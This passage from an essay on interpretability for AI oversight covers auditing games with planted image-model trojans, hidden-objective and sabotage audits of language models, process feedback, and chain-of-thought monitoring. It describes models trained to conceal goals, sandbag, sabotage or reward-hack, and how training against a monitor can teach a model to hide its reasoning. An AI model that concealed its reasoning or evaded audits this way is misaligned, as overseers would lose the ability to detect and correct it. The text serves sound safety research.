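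They tested the graphs by suppressing or inserting features in the original model and checking whether its answer changed as the graph predicted. For example, when they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed an intermediate step for "Texas". When they replaced that step with the features for "California", the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. A display that only looked convincing would probably fail this test. But the researchers found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are mostly successes.

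### Are experts harder to mislead?

In some experiments, explanations made end users more likely to accept wrong answers. There is little evidence that an overseer who understands neural networks is less likely to be misled by a persuasive but mistaken display, at least when it comes to reading the pictures. Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between people who had experience with image networks or feature visualization and people who had none. In the 2021 experiment with covered photographs, Zimmermann and colleagues used two of themselves as the experts. They had designed the task and knew exactly what it measured, but did only 1% to 6% better than the online participants.

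Expertise can even add a risk, because experts start with hypotheses. Dey and colleagues warned that people interpreting visualizations are more likely to notice the changes they expect, and published their own interpretations so that others could check them. An overseer who suspects that the shelter's classifier relies on snow may see snow in any pale, textured picture. Her mistakes also matter more than the clerk's, because a wrong conclusion about the network can affect every dog it labels afterwards.

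Being able to test what she sees protects her. Unlike the clerk, she has time to look at hundreds of photographs, cover parts of them, or silence a channel and run the network again. If the display attributes most of the "Labrador retriever" score to five channels, she can silence each one in turn, with only five more runs, and compare the fall in the score with the attribution.

Even silencing channels can mislead her if she does it one at a time. If any one of GoogLeNet's several floppy-ear detectors is enough to support the label, silencing another will barely change the score, and she may conclude that ears don't matter. To find out that they do, she has to silence all the detectors together, which means she must first guess that they detect the same thing.

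## Do such interfaces help people find faults in a model?

An overseer who suspects that a classifier relies on snow can test this by covering the snow or silencing a channel. In an audit, she usually has no suspicion to start from and has to find out whether anything is wrong with a trained network that does well on its test pictures. Olah ranked this use of interpretability first in 2019, and researchers have since tested it on networks in which they planted faults.

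### What an audit needs

Someone who explains a single decision already has the decision in front of her. An audit also has to cover photographs that nobody has taken yet. Suppose the shelter's classifier goes wrong on one photograph in a thousand, whenever a dog wears a red collar. If the overseer studies explanations for 50 photographs chosen at random, the chance that none of them shows the fault is

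0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95

She would need about 3,000 photographs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. If the collection contains no red collars, she won't see it however many photographs she checks. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues raise this objection to every method that explains a network's response to existing pictures. They add that someone who already has a picture that reveals the fault may learn as much by checking how the network labels it.

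Most of the 2018 interfaces explain a network's response to one photograph at a time. Even if an overseer spent only an hour on the many minor channels for each photograph, 3,000 photographs would take about a year and a half of full-time work. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and his co-authors conceded that their methods could show only specific aspects of a model's behavior, and they left "broader coverage" to future research. Activation atlases, the 2019 follow-up, cover far more examples at once, but only examples that someone has collected.

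The optimized pictures of channels are a partial exception. The program makes them from noise, so a picture could in principle show a red collar even if no photograph in the collection does. An overseer would still have to find that channel among thousands and recognize what it means.

An auditor who finds nothing wrong with a classifier can't tell whether it is sound or she missed a fault. Researchers therefore plant a fault themselves and count how often auditors find it.

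### The auditing game

Olah's team at OpenAI was already doing this in 2019 with its auditing game. In the example Hubinger gives in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, a network has been altered to label any image containing both a dog and a cat "rifle". The researcher playing the auditor has to work out exactly what was altered. She may use interpretability tools but may not look at images the network gets wrong.

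Without that rule the game could be trivial, because an auditor could show the network the 2018 article's photograph of a puppy next to a kitten and see it labelled a rifle. An auditor without such a photograph might trace which channels support "rifle" and notice dog and cat detectors among them. Olah wanted tools that let people find problems reliably, without having to "get lucky". He hoped that tools that could find a fault a colleague had hidden on purpose would also find faults that nobody had planted. Hubinger's post doesn't report how often the auditors won.

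Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, ran a larger version without human players. They called it "counterauditing" because it tests the auditing methods themselves. They collected 24 image networks with known abnormalities and trained 12 normal ones for comparison. They produced explanations of the same 50 photographs with every network and compared them using a measure of visual similarity. A method counted as detecting an abnormal network if that network's explanations differed more from the normal networks' explanations than any normal network's did.

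One of the five methods they tested, the caricature, is closely related to the 2018 grids. It generates a picture that excites a layer in the same pattern as a given photograph does. Like the other methods, it detected nearly all the networks whose accuracy on ordinary test pictures was visibly lower, but an overseer would have noticed those from their test scores anyway. The results were mixed for faults that hardly affected the scores:

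| Fault | Networks | Detected with caricatures |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden pattern in the picture triggers wrong labels | 6 | 6 |
| Training pictures had the number of their category printed on them | 4 | 1 |
| Training pictures had blurred faces | 1 | 0 |
| Training pictures of one category were missing | 3 | 0 |

The result in the first row is impressive because the 50 photographs didn't contain the hidden pattern. But detection here means only that the pictures looked unusual. The overseer would still have to work out what was wrong, and would rarely have a dozen fault-free networks for comparison.

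The result in the last row is worse for the shelter. One of the missing categories was "Welsh springer spaniel", so that network got every picture of the breed wrong. None of the five methods detected this fault, although a person with a few photographs of the breed would have found it in a minute. However, the similarity measure may have overlooked details that a person would have noticed.

### What an interface revealed about a game-playing agent

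*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which Olah and Carter co-wrote, applied the article's three building blocks to a network that plays the video game CoinRun. In the game, a character runs and jumps past buzzsaws and moving enemies to reach a coin at the end of the level. The network receives one small frame at a time and outputs a probability for each of nine actions, as well as a value, which estimates the chance that the character will reach the coin. It learned by reinforcement learning, trying actions and receiving a reward only for collecting the coin.

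All three building blocks needed changes. For attribution, the researchers replaced activation times gradient with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient as all the activations rise together from zero to their actual values. The contributions then add up to the change in the output, which the simpler formula doesn't guarantee.

They reduced dimensionality by factorizing the attributions from several thousand frames together, so each group of neurons kept its meaning from one frame to the next, unlike the groups in the 2018 article. They gave each group its own color, so a viewer could watch a whole run and see which objects raised the value and which lowered it.

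Optimized pictures failed almost completely, showing only clouds of color beyond the first layer whatever the researchers tried. The researchers suspected that the network recognized objects by small arrangements of pixels, a method that worked in the game but gave unpredictable results on other images. They used patches from real frames instead.

The resulting interface was good for explaining failures. In one, an enemy moved in front of a buzzsaw and hid it. The network has no memory, so it steered the character to the right in mid-air, and by the time the buzzsaw reappeared, the character could no longer avoid it. In another, the network output "down" to delay a jump, and the character stepped off a box onto an enemy.

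These explanations started from known failures, so they don't show that the interface can find faults. The researchers came closer to an audit when they searched for errors in the network's value estimates. They used an ordinary statistic, how much better or worse each action turned out than the network's value predicted, to find the largest surprises, and then used the interface to explain them. At one such moment, the value jumped from 95% to 98% because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background set off the coin detector. At another, it fell from 94% to 85% because the character, crouching in gray-blue against a mottled background, set off the buzzsaw detector. Both errors lasted a single step and didn't change what the character did.

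### Checking the interface by editing the network

Hilton and colleagues then tested whether they had understood the detectors correctly. If a group of neurons really detects buzzsaws, removing its signal should make the character run into buzzsaws and leave the rest of its play alone. Let v be the group's mix of channels and a the activations at one position. The edit replaces a with

a′ = a − ((a · v) / (v · v)) v

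This removes the part of a that points in the direction of v. In the invented dog example, the furry-ear group is the mix (2, 0, 1). The activations at the ear change from (4, 0, 2) to (0, 0, 0). Those at the muzzle hardly change, from (0, 3, 1) to (−0.4, 3, 0.8). The researchers built the formula into the weights of the next layer and ran each version of the network on 10,000 levels.

| Cause of failure | Original network | Buzzsaw detector removed | Detector for enemies moving left removed |
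|---|---|---|---|
| Buzzsaw | 0.37% | 12.76% | 0.36% |
| Enemy moving left | 0.16% | 0.16% | 4.69% |
| Enemy moving right | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.97% |
| Several causes or other | 0.08% | 0.05% | 0.07% |

Each edit mostly had the effect the researchers expected from using the interface. Removing the buzzsaw detector made collisions with buzzsaws about 34 times as common and had no measurable effect on the other failures. The second edit also increased collisions with enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can change direction. The 2018 article did not include a check of this kind.

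The network evidently also had other ways to detect buzzsaws, which the interface hadn't revealed. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, the original network failed 32.20% of levels because of them. Removing the detector had produced only about two fifths of that effect, and repeating the edit produced about half before it began to harm other abilities. An auditor who relied on the interface to list everything that affects the network's response to buzzsaws would have had an incomplete list.

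A second limitation, which matters even more for audits, is that the interface worked well only because the network had trained on a huge variety of levels. Two researchers judged that, on average, about 84% of the detectors made sense in networks trained on 100,000 levels, but only 20% did in networks trained on 100. The networks trained on 100 levels completed fewer than two thirds of the levels they hadn't seen. The judgments were subjective, and Hilton and colleagues called them illustrative, but by these scores the interface was hardest to read for the networks that most needed an audit. Unreadable detectors might be a warning, though an overseer couldn't tell from them what would go wrong.

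The game also contains an example of behavior nobody thought to test. The coin is always at the end of the level, so an agent seeking the coin acts the same as one running to the end. When later experiments moved the coin, CoinRun agents still headed for the end of the level. The interface had shown that coins raised the network's value estimate, so a viewer could easily have concluded that the agent would go wherever the coin was.

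### Planted faults in image models

Casper and colleagues tested whether people could use interpretability tools to identify planted faults. They retrained an image network to link 12 triggers to wrong labels. Each such link is called a trojan. A smiley-face sticker anywhere in a picture produced "bullfrog", and a strawberry sticker on a picture of a red wolf produced "goose". Other triggers changed the style of the whole picture, for instance by giving it the texture of elephant skin. The most realistic triggers were ordinary objects, such as a fork in the scene, which often produced "cicada". The network's accuracy on normal pictures fell by only 2.9 percentage points.

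They first tested 16 attribution methods, which produce saliency maps. They made the task easy by using pictures that already contained the trigger, so the methods only had to highlight it. Most struggled to do better than a simple edge detector.

The researchers then tested nine methods that generate pictures from the network itself, including two they had invented for the study. They surveyed 1,000 people: 100 saw pictures from each method, and another 100 saw pictures from all nine. Participants saw pictures generated for an affected label and had to choose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. With any single method, people chose correctly less than half the time. The best methods came from research on fooling networks and designed patches that reliably cause a chosen mistake. No method helped people identify the triggers that were changes of style.

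One of the less successful methods resembles the 2018 interface for channels. The researchers generated a picture for each of the ten hidden neurons that most raised the affected label's score. People did worse with these than with pictures generated for the label as a whole. Casper and colleagues thought that a trigger usually excites a pattern of many neurons, and that pictures of single neurons add distractions. The experiment didn't test the complete interface, since participants couldn't click through layers or see where a neuron fired.

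In some ways the test was easier than a real audit. Planted triggers tend to have a stronger effect than naturally occurring faults, the methods were given the affected label, and the right answer was always among the options. But the participants were survey respondents from the general public, and an expert with a week might have done better. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) reports that a competition on the same benchmark a year later beat the earlier best result of 49%. The winning entry was a modified version of the patch method, so the improvement again came from deliberately provoking mistakes.

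### Hidden objectives in language models

In March 2025, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, extended the auditing game to language models. They had trained a model to exploit flaws in the way its training scored answers, and to conceal this objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective investigated the model. Three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Amodei wrote that several teams succeeded and that some of them used interpretability tools productively.

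That is a success for auditing, but four teams are too few to show how much any one tool contributed. People also can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. Anthropic's July 2025 post *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an attempt to solve both problems by having AI systems do the auditing. An investigator agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the hidden objective in 13% of its attempts. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%.

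In one example, the agent used interpretability tools to form the hypothesis that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it by asking the model questions. Anthropic reported that interpretability and searching the training data were both key to winning this game. However, the researchers developed and tested the agent on the same model, so the result may not hold for others.

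Sheshadri and colleagues ran a broader test in February 2026. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or quietly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit the behavior. An investigator agent then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses.

The agent identified the behavior in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. Adding the best tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool used a second AI system to write many varied openings for texts, which the model then continued outside the usual chat format. Two similar tools scored above 50%. All three examine only what the model writes.

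The tools that looked inside the model helped less. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models trained most effectively against admitting the behavior, the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone. Sparse autoencoders, which continue the 2018 search for better groups of neurons by looking for combinations with clearer meanings, helped little overall. They did help with one set of models, which spoke skeptically about AI regulation. The agent found this behavior in 1 of 16 runs with chat, 8 of 16 with the autoencoders, and 15 of 16 with two of the outside tools.

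In one of the failures, the model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The autoencoders picked out a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests. This was a good clue, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and never guessed the behavior. An overseer looking at pictures of channels can likewise see a detector for snow and not think to ask whether the classifier would recognize a husky on grass.

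The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small AI model, and a more capable model might use such clues better. Sheshadri and colleagues also gave it no access to training data, so their benchmark doesn't test one of the two methods that Anthropic had found most useful.

### Can an audit do without interpretability?

Amodei argues that testing a model's behavior isn't enough when the suspected fault is deception. Testers learn something from talking to a model, but he compares this to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking him. A model that deceives people may also deceive its testers, so its behavior is poor evidence. This argument is weak for an ordinary image classifier, which isn't deceptive. If a classifier confuses huskies with wolves in snow, a varied set of test photographs will usually reveal the fault sooner than any display of its neurons.

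Behavioral tests can expose sabotage by language models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a light version of the audit Anthropic performs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated tester produced about 2,100 conversations with each model, and a researcher who didn't know which models were saboteurs had two hours to judge the results. He classified all five correctly, and gave each saboteur a probability above 97% of being one.

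This audit relied on the models' behavior and on a person reading their conversations. The automated tester's overall reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, because averages over thousands of conversations hid the evidence against the other two. The researcher found that evidence by reading the conversations that had scored as most suspicious. But the three models had not been trained to hide what they did, and all of them sometimes sabotaged work openly. Treutlein and colleagues say that models that conceal their aims, or behave well because they recognize a test, would be harder to catch.

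There is some evidence that behavior alone isn't always enough to reveal a model's faults. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game in which teams that could only question the models failed to identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests. This supports Amodei's argument, since the behavior of such models is misleading by design.

In their own results, interpretability helped least with the models that had learned best not to disclose their behavior. One would expect the opposite if its main advantage were that a model can't hide its internals. In its summary of the benchmark, Anthropic says that tools of this kind help "primarily on easier targets". The researchers had also given each model its behavior through brief extra training, which may leave unusually clear traces inside the model, so these tools might do even worse on a fault that developed gradually.

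The benchmark doesn't settle the question, because its models still showed their hidden behavior when the agent found the right situation. If a model misbehaved only after release, tools that test it from the outside would find nothing beforehand. Searching the training data might help if the fault came from something recognizable there, but auditors outside the company may not have the data. Looking inside the model may then be the only option left, and nobody has shown that it works reliably.

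I think interpretability is useful in audits as a source of leads, which auditors should then check against the model's behavior. It is plausible that audits of deceptive models require interpretability, but this is mostly untested. In 2025 Amodei set Anthropic the goal of making interpretability reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. In the 2026 benchmark, even the best outside tool missed the planted behavior in 42% of runs.

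## Could feedback on a model's reasoning make it decide for the right reasons?

Finding a fault in a classifier does not fix it, and retraining on better photographs works only for faults that the overseer can name and photograph. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* suggests a more direct repair, in which people look at how a network reaches its answers, judge the reasoning, and train the network on their judgments. In 2019 Olah, one of the article's authors, placed this process feedback third among the uses of interpretability. DARPA's program later found that users trust a system more if it can take their advice, but process feedback is meant to change the network, whether or not anyone trusts it more afterwards. It is the article's most direct proposal for oversight, but Olah and his co-authors did not build or test it.

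### Why judging the answers may not be enough

It is easy to write a formula for "give this photograph the correct label", but "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" calls much of what people want from a system "subtle, nuanced, and hard to describe mathematically". The paper gives making interesting art as an extreme example and suggests that milder cases arise almost wherever people are involved. Human feedback gets around the missing formula, because people can rate what a system does even if they can't define what they want.

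However, people can rate only what they see. A bias may be spread so thinly over a model's behavior that no single output looks wrong, or a model may follow a bad rule whose consequences never occur during training. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes a model from Rich Caruana's research that was meant to help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients needed care first. It had learned that asthma lowered a patient's risk. This looked true in the records because patients with asthma had received better care, so checking the predictions against those records would have confirmed the rule. A hospital that used the model would have given asthma patients a lower priority, although they are in greater danger.

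A doctor who saw a model count asthma in a patient's favor would object at once. Olah and his co-authors therefore propose showing people the model's decision process through an interface and training the model on their reactions, so that it makes the right decisions "for the right reasons".

### Disapproval as part of the loss

Training lowers a number called the loss, which normally measures how wrong the network's answers are. Process feedback adds a second term:

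loss = task error + λ × disapproval of the reasoning

The weight λ sets how much the reasoning counts. In this invented example, a network could learn to recognize huskies in two ways. One is by detecting snow, which works slightly better on the training photographs because nearly all the huskies in them are standing in snow.

| What the network relies on | Task error | Disapproval | Loss if λ = 0 | Loss if λ = 0.1 |
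|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 0.02 | 0.8 | **0.02** | 0.10 |
| The dog's face | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 | **0.06** |

In ordinary training, where λ is zero, relying on the snow gives a lower loss than relying on the face. Raising λ to 0.1 reverses this, even though a network that relies on the face makes a few more mistakes on the training photographs.

According to a note in the article, this is technically possible because essentially all the techniques behind the interfaces are differentiable. A program can therefore compute how a slight change in each of the network's parameters would change an attribution. Training can then reduce disapproval in small steps, just as it reduces error.

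Human feedback on a network's reasoning is hard to use in training because nobody can compute the gradient of a person's opinion, and no one has time to inspect the reasoning at every training step. The article doesn't explain how to handle these problems. The 2017 research on human feedback that it cites offers one solution, which is to train a second network to predict people's judgments and use its predictions instead. A simpler solution is to have people mark in advance what the network should ignore.

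### A classifier penalized for using the wrong pixels

Ross and his colleagues had tried the simpler solution a year before the article appeared. They call a model right for the right reasons if the rules it has learned generalize well and agree with what experts know. Olah and his co-authors use nearly the same phrase but don't cite Ross's paper.

For each training picture, a person marks the pixels that should be irrelevant. Aᵢ is 1 for a marked pixel and 0 for any other. Leaving out a standard penalty on large parameters, the loss for one picture is

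−log p(correct label) + λ Σᵢ (Aᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, and S is the sum of the log probabilities the network gives to all the labels. The first term is small when the network gives the correct label a high probability. The second adds up the squared slopes at the marked pixels, so it grows if slightly changing one of those pixels would shift the network's probabilities. Ross and colleagues shrank the slopes at irrelevant pixels instead of enlarging those at relevant ones because nobody knows how large the slopes at relevant pixels should be.

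They tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their small network read 96% of the ordinary test digits correctly. They then made a version with a decoy, a gray square in one corner of each picture. The square's shade indicated the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures.

Without the penalty, the network scored 99.6% on the training pictures and 55% on the test pictures, so it had learned to rely on the squares. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant and trained with the penalty, test accuracy rose to the level reached on ordinary digits.

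Engineers usually choose settings like λ by checking accuracy on pictures held back from training, but if those pictures contain the same decoy, the check favors networks that learned the wrong rule. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the two terms are about equally large. If λ is much higher, the network fails to learn the digits and does no better than guessing.

Marking can take less work than it sounds. In another experiment, two rules sorted tiny colored pictures equally well. One depended on the corner pixels and the other on three pixels at the top. The network always learned the corner rule, but its answers could not show this because they were the same under either rule. Penalizing it for using the corner pixels made it learn the other rule. This took about 1,000 marked pictures, or 5% of the collection, but 50 were enough if the training program included marked pictures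 at every step.

Ross and colleagues also had a method for cases where nobody knows which reasons are right. They trained one network, marked whatever it relied on most as irrelevant, trained a second network with that restriction, and repeated the process. An expert can then choose among networks that are accurate for different reasons. On the digits with decoys, the second network already matched the accuracy achieved on ordinary digits, although the method was given no information about the decoy squares. Some later networks relied on the squares again.

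### From pixels to channels

The digits were a convenient case because anyone could mark the small area containing the fault. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to say what a network should ignore when individual inputs mean little to people, as with most pixels. Marking parts of a photograph, for example, would not identify the pixels that make a classifier biased.

The 2018 interfaces could help here. If a channel's picture shows snow, the overseer can object to the channel itself, wherever in the photograph it fires. The penalty would then apply to the channel's attribution to "Siberian husky". Because she would be judging the concept of snow, one judgment could cover thousands of photographs.

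But a channel is also a less stable target than a pixel, because training can change what every channel detects but can't move the gray square to another part of the picture. If the classifier is penalized for using the snow channel, training could lower the loss by making it detect snow with a mixture of other channels that nobody has marked. The snow channel would then contribute nothing to "husky", but the classifier would still depend on snow. The CoinRun agent suggests that this could easily happen, since it retained other ways of detecting buzzsaws after researchers removed the detector they knew about.

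Even a penalty on pixels can be zero while the model still relies on them. Suppose the output is flat at 0 for shades of gray below 0.4, flat at 1 above 0.6, and rises steeply in between. If every training picture has a square with a shade of 0.1 or 0.9, the slope and the penalty are both zero for every picture, although the shade completely determines the answer. Ross and colleagues could rule out such a result because they had test pictures with random shades, and that check didn't depend on the slopes that the penalty had pushed down.

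### When a network learns to look right

Olah and his co-authors warn of this danger right after proposing process feedback. They say that it optimizes the model "to look the way we want in our interface", which may lead to the model fooling the people who use it. They add that related ideas had occasionally come up under the name "cognitive steganography". Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something innocent, such as a photograph. By analogy, a network would still carry out the reasoning that people object to, but in a form that looks harmless to them.

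Adjusting λ doesn't solve the problem, because the network in the invented example might have a third option, which is to detect snow in a way that the interface doesn't reveal.

| What the network relies on | Task error | Disapproval | Loss if λ = 0.1 | Loss if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, visibly | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| The dog's face | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Snow, hidden from the interface | 0.02 | 0.1 | **0.03** | **0.12** |

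At every value of λ, a network that relies on snow but hides it has a lower loss than one that relies on the face, because it causes the same disapproval and makes fewer mistakes. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training favors whatever lowers the loss, and the loss depends on what the overseer sees, which may differ from what the network does.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. Before process feedback, a picture of snow in the interface is good evidence that the network relies on snow, and its absence is fairly good evidence that it doesn't, because training didn't depend on what the interface showed. Afterwards, a display without snow could mean that the network no longer relies on snow, or that it still does in a way the interface doesn't show. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability"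 acknowledges that such training would put its techniques "in the middle of an adversarial setting".

The overseer may therefore lose an auditing tool by using it for training. Similarly, engineers could improve a classifier by training it on their test photographs, but they would then no longer know how well it does on photographs it hasn't seen.

How serious this is depends on whether training can more easily fix a fault or hide it. In the experiment with the digits, fixing it was evidently easy, since the network could use the strokes of the digit. Hiding seems more likely when the forbidden information is much more useful than anything else available, or when the interface shows only a small part of the network. The networks that Geirhos and his colleagues tampered with show that a hidden solution is possible, but not how often ordinary training would find one.

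### The problem of informed oversight

Paul Christiano, whom "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" thanks for conversations about safety, had named a more general version of this difficulty the informed oversight problem. Someone who trains a system by judging its actions can judge them well only if she knows enough about how the system produced them. For example, a teacher with good taste in essays still rewards copying if she gives top marks to an essay copied from a book she has never read.

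In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger reports that Olah compares process feedback to asking students to show their work. A teacher can take off marks when the work is missing, which rewards students for being understandable, or when the work is bad. Hubinger emphasizes the first. He thinks rewarding transparency could greatly help informed oversight, especially if the overseer has AI systems to assist her, and could steer training away from networks that nobody can read. Students can copy an answer and write the expected method above it, and Hubinger grants that this reward might likewise produce a model that only looks transparent.

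Interpretability is supposed to give the overseer the knowledge she lacks, but training on her judgments can make that knowledge less reliable. Process feedback therefore needs better interpretability than auditing does. An imperfect tool can still produce useful leads in an audit, but if its output becomes part of the loss, training may favor flaws that the tool misses.

Hubinger also describes a use of interpretability during training that puts less pressure on the tools. Olah's team was working on "model diffing", a systematic comparison of the concepts two models have learned. An overseer could compare a model with its earlier versions throughout training and stop if a worrying feature appeared, without adding her judgment to the loss.

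### Reading a language model's reasoning without grading it

The question has since become practical because many language models now write out their reasoning step by step, in a chain of thought, before they answer. People and other AI systems can read this text without any pictures of neurons. The record is incomplete because a model can also work things out without writing them down. Even so, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) reported that monitoring chains of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. This supports half of the 2018 argument, that people can learn things from a model's reasoning that they wouldn't learn from its behavior.

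The other half was to train on what people see there. This would be easy with language models, because the automated graders that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning could score its reasoning as well. But training a model against a monitor can teach it to hide its reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls the ability to read this reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. Its co-authors include Hubinger and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

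OpenAI says it monitors a model's reasoning but does not grade it. On September 28, 2026, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, early guidelines for the evidence a developer should have before continuing a large reinforcement learning run. The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that, under these guidelines, automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring. Graders should still penalize a model for exploiting flaws in its training tasks, but they penalize what the model does, and its reasoning remains available as evidence.

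The guidelines describe an ambition, and OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts that following the entire list would make a sufficiently advanced system safe. Developers can also break the rule by accident. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, from the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, reports that graders had access to chains of thought in some of the training for recent OpenAI models, and that Anthropic has made the same mistake. OpenAI investigated whether this had made its models harder to monitor, and the Redwood reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis.

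In March 2026, OpenAI reported in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* that models were bad at controlling what they wrote while reasoning. This was a reassuring sign, because a model that can't reshape its reasoning on request would presumably find it hard to disguise that reasoning from a monitor.

This may not last. In a November study from OpenAI, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase this control. They also found that models better at predicting text before any such training can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. They call both measures imperfect stand-ins for how well people can monitor a model, but expect monitoring to become harder as models become more capable.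 If they are right, keeping graders away from the reasoning removes only one cause of the problem. OpenAI now evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

Even if graders never see the reasoning, a developer who reads it and continues only the runs where it looks good is still selecting for reasoning that looks good. Choosing among ten runs affects the reasoning much less than adjusting every parameter many thousands of times, so the reasoning keeps most of its value as evidence for the overseer. That value falls with every retry, which also limits Olah's mulligan.

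### Should activations be off limits too?

The 2018 proposal was about activations and attributions, and there is a serious case for training on them even if developers don't train on the chain of thought. Any computation that determines a model's answer must appear in its activations, even if the model omits it from its written reasoning. A measure based on activations would therefore be harder to satisfy dishonestly, provided someone could read them well enough. An overseer may also know about a fault that no available training example corrects. Refusing to train on activations would keep her instruments reliable, but that is of little use if she has to deploy the faulty model anyway.

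This case is strongest if the overseer uses separate tools for training and checking. An overseer might use one attribution method to penalize reliance on snow, then check for that reliance with a different method and new photographs. Ross and colleagues did something similar when they used slopes for training and random shades for testing.

The weak point is the condition "well enough". Because the techniques are differentiable, training can use the exact direction to change each parameter to make the display look better, which is the most efficient way to find the display's blind spots. A second tool helps only if it doesn't share them. In the 2026 benchmark of planted behaviors, tools for examining the inside of language models often gave the investigator little help, even though nobody had trained the models against those tools. Relying on them as the final check on a model that had been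 through such training would be risky.

OpenAI has a more cautious use for model internals. On November 16, 2026, it signed agreements with four outside assessors, as Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, the interpretability company Goodfire, will place researchers at OpenAI to analyze the insides of its models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. Another, Apollo Research, will assess whether training gave models an incentive to work against their developers and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. In both cases, people will examine the model during training and decide how to respond to what they find. This is closer to a continuous audit than to the feedback Olah and his co-authors had in mind.

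## Can people learn about the world by looking inside a network?

Auditing and process feedback both address the worry that a network has learned something wrong. The zoologist at the animal shelter hopes it has learned something right about dogs that she doesn't know yet, and she uses the network only as an instrument for studying them. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* covers her case only with the phrase "scientific curiosity", which could also mean curiosity about networks themselves. Olah was also curious about networks in this way. He told 80,000 Hours that if an alien organism landed on Earth and could do what neural networks do, everybody would be "falling over themselves" to find out how.

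### Ideas that have no name

The article supports her hope mainly where it explains why semantic dictionaries use pictures. It argues that a network might learn abstractions that seem "alien to us", and that clear examples would represent these better than words. Children learn what a dog is in much the same way, by seeing dogs rather than hearing a definition.

Learning about the world this way assumes that networks contain ideas people lack, and that people can pick them up from examples. The article demonstrates neither. The detectors it describes respond to ears, snouts, fur and other things people already recognize, partly because those are the detectors people can describe. A picture of a completely unfamiliar idea might look like a meaningless jumble, but so might a picture of a neuron that responds to an arbitrary mixture of things. To tell them apart, one would have to test whether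 studying the examples lets people do something they couldn't do before.

### The telescope

The article cites two earlier works that make a fuller case. Olah (2015), in *Visualizing Representations*, described work he had mostly done as an intern at Google. He already called visualization techniques "basic building blocks" for understanding networks, and he thought they could also help people understand data. He compared looking at a network's hidden layers to looking through a telescope, which teaches people something about the telescope but, more remarkably, about the stars.

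Olah's best example was a map of Wikipedia. Google researchers had trained a network to predict which words occur in a piece of text, and it had learned a list of numbers for every article in English. Articles about similar things had similar lists. Olah arranged a random sample of the articles on a flat page using t-SNE, a dimensionality reduction method designed to keep similar items close together. A large fraction fell into five areas: sports, music, films, species and science. The size of the sports area surprised him until he realized that individual athletes, teams, stadiums and seasons often have their own articles.

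That is a modest finding about Wikipedia, and anyone could check it by sorting a sample of articles by hand. Olah wasn't sure the map was very useful and offered it as a proof of concept.

When Olah examined a network that translated English into French, he learned about the network but little about English. The network's representation of a sentence, at the point where it began translating, depended mostly on the first word. Olah wrote that a scratch on a lens is highly visible to the person looking through it, and that most of what people learn about networks comes from unexpected behavior of this kind. But such behavior is easy to recognize only if people know roughly what they should see. The zoologist doesn't know what separates the two breeds, so she could easily mistake a quirk of the network for a fact about dogs.

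Olah also argued that nobody can fully understand a model without understanding the data it works on. When people asked why researchers didn't use simpler models that they understood, he replied that people don't understand how to recognize objects in pictures, so any model they really understood could not be doing it. He didn't mean this as a proof, but if it is roughly right, networks are hard to read because they have learned things people don't understand, which is also why reading them is valuable.

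### A tool for drawing bold letters

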